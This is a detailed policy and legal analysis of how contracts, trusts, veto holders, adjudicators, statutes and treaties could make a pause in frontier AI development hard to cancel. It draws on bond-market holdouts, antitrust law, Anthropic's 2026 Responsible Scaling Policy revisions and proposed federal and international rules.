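2. The trust has a large number of beneficiaries, such as the members of a local business association. The trustee can sue for the payment but has no power to waive it.
3. Only the beneficiaries, acting unanimously, can give up the payment, and they cannot sell their interests in the trust.
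4. The trustee shares the money with the other party to the contract, which therefore has a reason to report the change.

The unanimity rule, not the expense of collecting signatures, would protect a pause. If a trust had 100,000 beneficiaries and obtaining each one's consent cost $200, the total would be $20 million, or 0.25% of the $8 billion that the parties stand to gain. Now suppose the parties offer each beneficiary $40,000, or $4 billion in all. Anyone who refuses can block the whole deal, so each has reason to hold out for more, and if enough of them do, the parties cannot afford the total. If the consent of 75% of the beneficiaries were enough, one refusal could not block the deal and this incentive would disappear.

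Naming a large group as beneficiaries of the contract would be cheaper than setting up a trust. *Broadcast Contracting* (Geis 2012) describes how a promisor can take on obligations to a class of outsiders by signing with one willing counterparty, and recommends that courts require such rights to be explicit. Davis prefers a trust because scattered beneficiaries may not bother to sue. They could bring a class action, but the lawyers running it could settle, which would give the developer a single party to negotiate with. A trustee who can sue but has no power to consent to cancelling the contract avoids that problem.

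Davis assumes that one party loses when the contract changes and will want to report it. In a pause, when G is positive, the holder gains from the release and could then also collect the reward for reporting the developer. A developer that foresaw this would be wary of asking for a release.

The technique has a serious gap, however. Davis says it catches only a binding change to the contract, and that the trustee could not sue if one party merely declined to enforce its rights for a time. A friendly holder could let the developer resume training without objecting. To prevent this, the outsider would need its own right to enforce the pause and enough information to know when the developer had broken it.

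Davis knew of nobody who had used the full technique to prevent changes to a contract. The closest examples were Canadian securitizations, in which a trust buys loans or other financial assets with money raised from investors. Lawyers named groups such as the members of the United Way of Greater Toronto as beneficiaries, so that nobody could easily gather the consents needed to end the trust early.

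Giving a second outsider a veto can weaken the pause if that outsider would gain from a release and the two may pay each other. A release is then possible when V + G exceeds the sum of their losses. Suppose that V + G is $8 billion, a charity would lose $12 billion from a release, and an investment fund would gain $5 billion. With the charity alone, the pause would hold, because $12 billion is more than $8 billion. Adding the fund reduces the combined loss to $7 billion, so the fund can help to buy the charity's consent. If the contract bans payments, adding the fund does no harm, because the charity's refusal is still enough to block a release.

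Outsiders with vetoes protect the pause best when the same reason would not persuade all of them to cancel it. For example, news that a foreign project is catching up might persuade a domestic security body to consent, but it would not persuade a foreign government that welcomed the project's progress.

### Bondholders who refused to settle

Bond markets provide the best evidence that scattered holders can block a deal. Section 316(b) of the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939 protects each bondholder's right to receive principal and interest when due, and to sue for them, on the corporate bonds it covers. With narrow exceptions, a majority of holders cannot take away either right without that bondholder's consent. A company that wants to reduce what it owes on these bonds has to persuade every holder, pay the holdouts in full or go through bankruptcy, where a majority can bind the rest.

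Companies have found ways around the rule. In *Marblegate Asset Management v. Education Management*, a federal appeals court decided in 2017 that the section prohibits only changes to a bond's core payment terms. Education Management had moved its assets to a new subsidiary, so a dissenting bondholder kept its legal claim, but against a company with no assets. An AI developer could try to escape a pause contract in the same way, by moving its staff, chips and model weights to a company that had never signed it. The contract would therefore have to bind affiliates and any buyer of those assets.

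Governments have no bankruptcy court, so holdouts can resist them for longer. Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of bonds in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered new bonds worth roughly 30 cents on the dollar, and holders of about 93% of the debt accepted. The others kept their original claims. Several of them, led by an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott Management, sued in New York. In 2012 a judge ordered Argentina not to pay the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid the holdouts. Argentina lost its appeals and defaulted again in July 2014. In 2016 a new government agreed to pay the four largest holdouts about $4.65 billion, roughly three-quarters of what they claimed.

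A small minority of creditors resisted Argentina's government for more than a decade. They wanted money and settled when the offer was high enough, so the case shows that holdouts can delay a deal rather than prevent it forever. Delay may be enough if a pause only needs to last months. The holdouts also depended on a court order that stopped banks from passing on Argentina's payments. An outsider with a veto over a pause would need an equally effective order against training runs.

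The dispute hurt many people besides the parties. Argentina had little access to international bond markets until 2016, and investors who had accepted its offer went unpaid because of other investors' lawsuit. Since 2014, most new international government bonds have included clauses that let a large majority of bondholders bind them all. Borrowers and lenders evidently decided that the power to hold out did too much harm. Davis reports that scholars already disagreed in 2006 about whether unanimity clauses in government bonds were a deliberate choice or had survived through inertia.

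An outsider with a veto could demand billions of dollars for permission to resume work on a model that was now safe. The contract can reduce this danger by limiting the veto to early cancellation. If an independent adjudicator finds that the developer has met the agreed conditions for lifting the pause, the developer should not need anyone's consent to resume.

### Deterring renegotiation with secret messages

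The scheme in which a worker answers a new offer with a secret coin toss is meant to prevent renegotiation without relying on an outsider's judgment. In *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), a mediator tosses the coin and handles the worker's messages. The 2026 version removes the mediator. The messages stay secret during renegotiation and become public if the original contract is carried out, so a court can check that the employer paid the right amount.

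An example with invented figures shows why the coin toss deters the employer. A salesperson's commission costs her employer $100,000 on average, but because it is uncertain, she values it the same as a fixed salary of $95,000. Once she has done the work, replacing the commission with a fixed $96,000 would benefit them both. Suppose the employer offers this and she reports the offer. Her old contract then becomes worth the same to her as a fixed $60,000 if the coin lands heads, or a fixed $150,000 if it lands tails, so she accepts the new offer after heads and rejects it after tails. The employer pays $96,000 half the time and at least $150,000 the other half, an average of at least $123,000. If it cuts its offer to just above $60,000, the average is still at least $105,000, so it does better to make no offer and pay the commission, which averages $100,000.

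These results assume that the employer is indifferent to risk, that the worker dislikes it, and that the employer cannot observe the worker's effort. They also assume that the old contract stays in force until both agree to replace it. Attar and colleagues show that the scheme can still work when the parties may renegotiate any number of times.

The worker's dislike of risk matters a great deal in the example. She needs a possible gain of $55,000 to balance a possible loss of $35,000, and that difference makes the gamble expensive for the employer. A large AI company and a government may treat gains and losses much more evenly. Suppose the developer asks for a release, the holder reports it, and a coin toss decides which of them will owe the other $20 billion if the pause continues. The developer can demand $20 billion from the holder as part of the release. If the holder has lost the toss,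 it will agree, because it would owe that sum anyway and gains $2 billion from the release. The developer then gains $26 billion in total. If the holder has won the toss, it will refuse, and the developer loses $20 billion. The developer therefore gains $3 billion on average by asking, and each request has an even chance of ending the pause, so this version of the scheme would not protect a pause contract.

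### Choosing who holds the veto

A good outsider to trust with the veto would lose from an early release, earn nothing from the developer or the holder, and be able to withstand threats from both.

| Veto holder | Reason to keep the pause | Independence | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Its mission, if that includes preventing harm from AI | High if it has its own endowment | Government can threaten its tax status, and donors can leave |
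| Insurer | The claims it would have to pay | Limited, since developers pay its premiums | Regulators and large customers |
| Employees | Concern about the danger | Low, since many own shares | Dismissal and pressure from colleagues |
| Foreign state | Its own safety, or a wish to slow a competitor | High | Trade, military and diplomatic threats |
| Rival developer | The customers it would lose | High, until it also wants to resume | The same race and often the same government |

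A charity with an endowment, a single purpose and a ban on accepting payment is probably the best protection against an attempt to buy consent. It is weaker against a government that wants the pause to end. It would help to place the charity abroad and give it a board that neither the developer nor the holder appoints. Anthropic created a related arrangement, a trust that has a say in choosing the company's directors, but a company can more easily influence a veto held inside it.

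An insurer has money at stake, but it limits how much it will pay. If a policy covers up to $1 billion and resuming raises the chance of a full claim by 10 percentage points, the insurer's L is only $100 million, which a higher premium would offset. An insurer would be a strong veto holder only if it covered far larger losses than insurers normally accept, or if it had to protect a reputation like the one Schelling describes.

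Employees know more about the models than most outsiders do, and many are concerned, as the 1,134 who signed the letter on pacing showed. But employees who own shares gain when the company resumes work, so their L may be below zero. A majority of employees might well vote for a release. A unanimity rule would let a single committed employee block one, provided that employees kept their veto after being fired.

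A foreign state would be harder for a company to buy or intimidate. An allied country with no frontier developer might have good reason to fear an accident and little to gain from a race. But the United States would be reluctant to let another country decide when an American company may resume work, and could pressure any ally that depended on it for defense.

Rival developers have the most direct financial reason to veto a developer's release from a pause. Suppose that two developers have paused and each can veto the other's release. If one resumes alone, it gains $6 billion and its rival loses $7 billion, so it cannot afford to buy the rival's consent. But if both resume, each might gain $2 billion from selling new models. They will then release each other without payment, however much that harms the public.

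Professional sports leagues use this kind of mutual control. Davis describes a basketball agreement that barred teams and players from renegotiating individual contracts between March 1 and June 30 each year, and a hockey agreement that banned such renegotiation entirely. These rules restrain each team and player, but the league and the players' union can rewrite them together.

A promise to treat every developer equally does not stop a veto holder from releasing them all. Under a most-favored-nation clause, a holder that released one developer would have to offer the others the same terms. Davis notes that such a clause does not discourage a party from making a change it is willing to offer everyone. A government worried about China might be glad to release all its developers at once. A joint pause therefore needs at least one veto holder that does not build frontier models and does not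 answer to that government.

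## The view that release should stay possible

A veto that blocks a bad release can also block a good one. If a pause starts to do more harm than good, the public is better off if somebody can end it. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it dropped its own commitment to pause.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic argued in the new version that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety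 research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. He also saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and governments had acted slowly. Some safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve alone. The research organization RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". A pause that lasted until a developer reached that level could go on for years.

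Anthropic changed a company policy on its own, not a contract. Its chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps choose directors. The board and Amodei approved this change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes TIME's report. The episode shows what a developer came to want as competition tightened, but it isn't evidence of how a government or an investor would answer a request for release.

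An appendix to the policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
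- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though not necessarily a delay.

These commitments are weakest in a close race. The one that depends on a lead does not apply if a competitor is a few months behind, nor does the other if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic judges how close and how careful its competitors are.

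Four revisions followed between April and July 2026, and none restored the old promise. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which Anthropic described as a clarification. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps the appendix but changes the definition of a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

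A developer with no duty to pause may still do so, as Anthropic did in November. Besides delaying its next training run, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the training delay could go beyond January if safety and security progress fell short, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

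### Why the parties cannot list every exception

Economists and lawyers call a contract incomplete when it does not settle what the parties must do in every situation that could arise. O'Keefe explains in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* that most contracts are incomplete because negotiation takes time and money, people overlook unlikely outcomes, and nobody can be sure how a court will read a given phrase. Agreements about advanced AI are even harder to make complete, because the drafters may not know what the possible outcomes are. O'Keefe compares this to rolling a die from a closed bag without knowing how many sides it has.

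Suppose a pause contract bans training any model stronger than the one that failed its test. Months later, criminals use a rival's model to hack into hospitals, and the best defense would be a stronger model trained to find and fix software flaws. Or researchers might discover that the test was faulty, or a foreign developer with poor safeguards might take the lead. The drafters could write exceptions for these cases, but not for cases they didn't foresee.

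Anthropic's record supports this argument. The company defined its threshold for automated AI research in February, revised the definition in April, and revised it again in July, conceding that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". A contract that fixed the February wording would have bound the parties to a trigger that Anthropic found unsatisfactory within weeks.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that any rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder if its drafters foresaw the future correctly, but makes the right action harder if they did not. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk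 was high. A pause triggered by the first finding might have lasted all that time without anyone establishing that the danger was real.

Karnofsky also reports that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so it was under enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not. Karnofsky does not think this led to unreasonable decisions. A pause contract with a $10 billion bond would create at least as much pressure, which is a good reason to have someone other than the developer decide whether the trigger has occurred.

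If the contract contains no suitable exception, the law provides only a narrow one. American courts may excuse a party when an unexpected event destroys a basic assumption of the contract, but O'Keefe notes that a change in market conditions is usually not enough. In a standard example, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat price, and then fighting closes the Suez Canal. The closure lengthens the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles, but the shipowner must still complete it. A developer whose rival has caught up would probably not be excused either. The developer would have a better case if a new law or government order prevented it from pausing. A government that wanted the pause to end might therefore be able to create the excuse itself, much as it could use a waiver written into a statute.

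### Comparing a rigid pause with a waivable one

Whether the holder should have the power to release depends on how likely the pause is to prove harmful and how often the holder would use the power wrongly. Let:

- p = the chance that the pause, once in force, does more harm than good.
- H = society's loss if a harmful pause continues.
- q = the chance that the holder releases a pause that is still doing good.
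- D = society's loss from that wrongful release.

Assume for now that the holder always ends a harmful pause. The expected losses are then:

- Rigid pause: p × H
- Waivable pause: (1 − p) × q × D

The waivable pause is better when q is below pH ÷ ((1 − p)D). In the running example, D is the $42 billion that society as a whole would lose. Suppose H is $30 billion.

| Chance that the pause is harmful (p) | Expected loss from a rigid pause | A waivable pause is better if q is below |
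|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5 billion | 4% |
| 20% | $6 billion | 18% |
| 40% | $12 billion | 48% |
| 60% | $18 billion | Any value of q |

If a wrongful release could cause a catastrophe that made D ten times as large, a 20% chance of a harmful pause would justify a waivable contract only if q were below about 2%.

Race pressure raises both p and q, so it strengthens the case for an exit while making the holder less fit to control one. Suppose that p is 20% and q is 10% before a rival catches up. The expected loss is then $6 billion for the rigid pause and about $3.4 billion for the waivable one. After the rival catches up, p is 40% and q is 60%, and the expected loss rises to $12 billion for the rigid pause and about $15.1 billion for the waivable one. The rigid pause is now the better choice, even though the pause is twice as likely to be harmful as before.

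By the argument about V + G, the holder always releases when that sum is positive. In that case q is 100%, and a waivable pause is the same as no pause. With these figures, a waivable pause is then better only when p exceeds about 58%, and a pause with that high a chance of doing harm was a mistake from the start.

### A minimum length and a price for leaving

A commitment can be partly binding. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend. The person will also learn later how badly they need the money, and a completely fixed plan couldn't take that into account. In the model, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Under some conditions, that minimum is the only restriction needed, and the person can freely choose how much more to save.

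The same reasoning suggests a minimum length for a pause. Suppose the right length is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 months. The holder will learn the right length during the pause, but race pressure will make it want to stop 3 months too early. Suppose also that the harm from a mistake rises with the square of the error. The best minimum is then 7 months. The holder could choose a longer pause, but would do so only if the right length was more than 10 months. The average squared error is 4.5, compared with about 5.3 for a fixed pause of 8 months and 9 if the holder has complete freedom. If race pressure makes the holder want to stop 4 or more months too early, letting it choose has no benefit and a fixed pause of 8 months is best.

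A contract can also allow exit with a penalty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) examines escape clauses in trade agreements. Governments promise low trade barriers without knowing how much pressure domestic industries will put on them later. An escape clause lets a government raise barriers temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and cooperation collapses. A penalty that is too large keeps them from using the clause when they most need relief, so they may break the agreement instead. A well-chosen penalty makes the agreement last longer, and having an exit makes governments more willing to sign.

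A developer that sees even a small chance of an endless pause may refuse to sign any pause contract. Karnofsky expects that a company would throw out a policy it finds unreasonable once the policy began to constrain it.

An early proposal for AI policies relied on embarrassment to discourage developers from setting their policies aside. In a 2023 text that Karnofsky reproduces, the evaluation group METR suggested that a developer might continue its work despite its policy if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone. If he is right, the requirement would barely deter developers, and they would use the exception too often.

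Money is a more reliable price for leaving, but a plain fee lets out the developers that gain most from leaving, and that gain is weak evidence that the pause is harmful. A refundable deposit works better. Suppose the developer must pay $20 billion before it resumes, and an adjudicator later returns the money if the exit was justified. If the developer would gain $6 billion, it will leave only if it thinks the chance of a refund is above 70%. If a rival catches up and the gain rises to $9 billion, a chance above 55% is enough. Once the gain exceeds $20 billion, the deposit no longer deters the developer. The deposit must also go to someone other than the holder, because a friendly holder would hand it back.

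In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments accept the cost voluntarily because they want to keep trading under the agreement. That motive weakens if the next AI model may decide the race, as does a holder's concern for its reputation.

### Release by test, date or adjudicator

In the arrangements discussed so far, the holder or the developer decides when to leave. O'Keefe mainly proposes that parties agree now to be bound by some decisions made later, when more is known, and set standards in advance to limit those decisions. The parties can give such a decision to someone else, who can judge whether the pause should end separately from whether the parties want it to.

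| Way of ending the pause | What decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The wishes of developer and holder | Both may want to end a useful pause |
| Preset test | Whether the developer's safeguards pass | The test may be wrong, easy to game or impossible to pass |
| Expiry date | The calendar | The danger may remain |
| Named adjudicator | An independent judgment under agreed standards | The adjudicator may err, or the parties may influence it |

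A preset test leaves the least room for argument, but whoever writes it has to predict which safeguards will matter. An expiry date limits the damage from a harmful pause without requiring that prediction. If the pause can be renewed, though, anyone who wants development to resume needs only to block the renewal. If the pause instead continues until an adjudicator lifts it, delay and deadlock keep it in place.

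O'Keefe describes several types of adjudicator. In expert determination, a specialist gives a binding answer, usually faster and more cheaply than a court. English courts overturn such answers only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, partiality or a serious departure from the expert's instructions. The contract should usually name a body to appoint the expert, because a particular person chosen years in advance may retire, die or develop a conflict of interest. The 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft gave a related task to an expert panel. A dispute board, common in construction, typically has three neutral experts who follow a project from the beginning, so it would already know the developer's models when the trigger occurred. Arbitration is more formal, but its awards are easier to enforce, including abroad.

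The adjudicator also needs a standard that a court will uphold. O'Keefe contrasts two cases about publishing contracts. One court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because industry practice gave those words a meaning. Another refused to enforce a promise to use "best efforts" to agree on a renewal because there was no objective way to measure those efforts. A court could likewise refuse to enforce a clause that lifts the pause once risk is "acceptable". A safer clause would list the threats the developer must address, the tests it must run and the evidence it must hand over.

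Suppose that under race pressure, with p still at 40%, an adjudicator wrongly releases a useful pause 5% of the time and wrongly continues a harmful one 30% of the time. The expected loss is about $4.9 billion, compared with $12 billion for a rigid pause. The adjudicator remains the better choice until it wrongly releases a useful pause one time in three.

These tools were designed mainly for parties who disagree. O'Keefe warns that renegotiation can go badly for a party whose bargaining position has weakened, and suggests making the stronger party pay heavily if talks fail. In a pause contract, the parties may agree too easily. If the developer and the holder both want release, an arbitrator who hears only from them will hear no case for the pause, and if they settle, the arbitrator may have nothing left to decide. The contract therefore has to make the arbitrator's finding a condition of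 every release and give someone other than these two parties the right to present evidence against release.

### Whether race pressure would open any exit

The history of Anthropic's policy is the best evidence for the objection that developers will use any exit once the race is close. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the company widened its exit. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version removed the duty itself, before Anthropic had ever used the exit.

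A reader replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong concluded that a company has committed to nothing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that the change took a year of hard work. That effort made the commitment harder to change, but it did not prevent the change as Anthropic's models approached the higher thresholds. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of them.

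Williams and Freund still think openly dropping the promise to pause was better than the alternatives. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and that keeping the promise while relying on its exit clause would have tempted the company to understate how much its models added to the risk. They also accept that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Their argument is strongest for a promise that nobody can enforce, whereas a pause contract could deny the developer control over both the exit clause and its wording.

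Exits that depend on the developer's own safeguards resist race pressure best, because a rival's progress does not make a dangerous model safe. An independent adjudicator could apply the safeguards test and correct it if it proved faulty. An expiry date is also hard to exploit, provided the parties cannot move it earlier. Letting a party pay to leave is weaker, since the gain from leaving can outgrow any fixed price, and exit by consent is the weakest. But two willing parties can also remove the adjudicator, the date or the price from the contract, so each of these exits still needs an outsider who can veto changes to the release rules.

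Anthropic worries about a careless rival taking the lead, but an exit for that case is much harder to protect from misuse. Race pressure itself would trigger it, and two paused developers could each cite the other's preparations as grounds to resume. To make this less likely, the contract should require proof that a rival has already trained or released a specific dangerous model, since a forecast that it is "on track" to do so is easy to produce. The exit should also allow only the work that the rival's model makes necessary, such as building defenses against it, and leave the rest of the pause in force.

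## The view that only legislation or a treaty can hold a pause

Even a contract that is hard to cancel binds only the companies that sign it. A rival that never signed can keep training, and its progress gives a developer that did sign more to gain from resuming. Some researchers conclude that a lasting pause needs a law covering every developer in a country, or a treaty covering every country that matters.

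### What a contract cannot reach

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recommend a contract but don't expect it to last. They propose that AI companies first publish who can stop a training run or a release, then sign a contract that gives an outsider that power. A law would follow. In their view a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer told to stop when years of work are at stake could withdraw, restructure the company, or move the work to a country the contract doesn't reach.

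The contract would place a team of supervisors inside each developer, with the same access as employees. A fund that all the participating developers pay into, run by an independent body, would pay them. They would take a concern to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, whom the developer could not dismiss, would have the power to stop it from doing any of the following:

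- starting a training run above a published size
- releasing a model above a published level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, which is a closed test environment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues leave the detailed rules for later but list what those rules should cover, including the evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The developer would have a fast right of appeal, and anyone who overrode a stop would have to publicly give their name and reason. The supervisors would also record their decisions not to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, as a warning because it had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

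The developer could not lift a stop by itself under these rules. But an emergency stop would lapse unless the independent body extended it, so a body friendly to the developer, or deadlocked, could end the stop by doing nothing.

For the long run, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions, because a contract cannot bind a company that refuses to sign. Their model is banking before the United States had a central bank, when the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumors spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. This work later came under statute. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments. An AI developer would lose little by leaving a safety agreement unless cloud providers, insurers and investors refused to deal with companies outside it, as Rosenbacke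 and colleagues urge them to do.

Better drafting can address part of this argument, but a contract cannot bind a rival that refuses to sign it. A $10 billion bond already held in escrow by a neutral agent makes withdrawal expensive, and also binding affiliates and buyers of the developer's chips makes it harder to avoid the contract by restructuring.

If a law covers every developer, each has less reason to lobby for repeal than it would have to seek release from a private contract. In the earlier example of two paused developers, one that resumes alone gains $6 billion, but each gains only $2 billion if both resume. A private release can let one developer resume alone, whereas repeal frees both. The law loses this advantage if officials can exempt a single company, which could then train while its rivals remained paused.

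### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Developers could try to solve the problem of rivals by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do, so that nobody has to pause alone. But each company's promise would then depend on its competitors' promises, which creates an antitrust risk.

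Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

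The features that make a pause effective also make it easier to challenge in court. A binding commitment is evidence that an agreement exists. If the companies must also notify one another of failed tests, verify that everyone has stopped and penalize anyone who resumes, they are doing what a cartel does to enforce its agreement. A pause that each company can abandon at will carries much less legal risk, but it is also much less effective.

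Safety may not be a defense against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, class actions and triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

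A common auditor reduces the risk, because each developer signs only with the auditor and promises nothing directly to a rival. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one developer's failed test would still halt another's work, so the contracts together would function like a coordinated restraint. Courts can treat separate contracts with a go-between as part of one conspiracy. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organized a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, each of which had signed its own contract with Apple. The auditor could avoid most of this danger by making each developer's pause depend only on its own test results, but then a developer that failed would pause while its rivals kept working.

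A pause contract between one developer and a government or an investor also carries less antitrust risk, because the other party is not a competitor. Private parties must therefore choose between a pause by one developer, which leaves its rivals free to continue, and a joint pause, which may be unlawful. This is the best argument for legislation. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability threshold, each would be obeying the law instead of carrying out an agreement with its rivals, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

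Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but, as of June 2026, the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and a smaller step would be for them to say when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. That would make a federal lawsuit less likely but would not prevent suits by states or private plaintiffs.

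### Who could lift the restrictions proposed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal rules in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a model's deployment, so the plan has no halt that anyone could lift.

Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over new aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could stop a release only on those grounds, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Those protections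 would matter just as much when officials lifted a block, since a favored company might get an early release.

Amodei's outline of November 30 extends the government's power to training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article about the outline, reports that the government could block an internal training run through a defined administrative process. A qualified agency would also stop models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security. Parekh calls the combination close to a license to train. The agency would end a halt by finding the developer's safeguards adequate, so it would have much the same power as the holder of a pause contract. Under a president who wanted faster development, the agency could accept weaker safeguards without a change in the law.

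Two other parts of the outline would be harder to relax. One is a mandatory wait, which Parekh says would last 60 to 90 days, before a developer uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If the statute fixes the length, the wait ends on a known date and no official has to decide whether to lift it. The other is Amodei's proposal that federal law set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A developer in a state with its own strict law would then stay bound even if the federal government relaxed its rule.

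On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as safeguards are proven. Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement, which leaves the companies free to lift the limits on their own.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed international proposal. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, likely to cause human extinction if built with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models already exceeded. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster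 of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Either country could block a change, which Scher and colleagues argue makes the limits resilient to short-term pressure. But the two countries could weaken or lift the limits whenever they agreed, because amendments take effect once the council reaches consensus. Other countries could recommend changes but not veto them. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could unilaterally change the training limits for up to thirty days, and the draft does not limit this power to tightening them.

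The United States and China would therefore be in much the same position as a developer and a holder that both want to cancel. They might both want to cancel if they suspected that someone else was secretly building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders could end up weighing that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building one themselves. Giving more countries a veto would make cancelling harder, but the drafters kept the council small so that it could respond quickly.

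The treaty does reach rivals that a national law cannot. The drafters estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. An American statute would free US developers from worrying about one another, but the US government would still worry about China.

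### Repeal, waiver and withdrawal

Laws can be repealed too. In 1993, Congress banned research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The Bush administration asked for a repeal in early 2003, and Congress agreed that November in the annual defense bill. The repeal took about nine months and required the consent of the House, the Senate and the president, after a public debate. Congress kept part of the restriction by still requiring its specific approval for engineering work on such a weapon. The ban had lasted ten years, far longer than any pause that AI companies have discussed, but it ended when the president and Congress thought national security required the research.

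A waiver written into a statute is much easier to use. The Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995 called for the United States to open an embassy in Jerusalem by the end of May 1999. Until the embassy opened, the State Department could spend only half of its budget for acquiring and maintaining buildings abroad, a penalty that worked somewhat like a bond. But the president, acting alone, could suspend the penalty for six months at a time by reporting to Congress that national security required it. Although large majorities in both chambers had passed the act, presidents of both parties suspended the penalty repeatedly from 1999 until the embassy opened in 2018.

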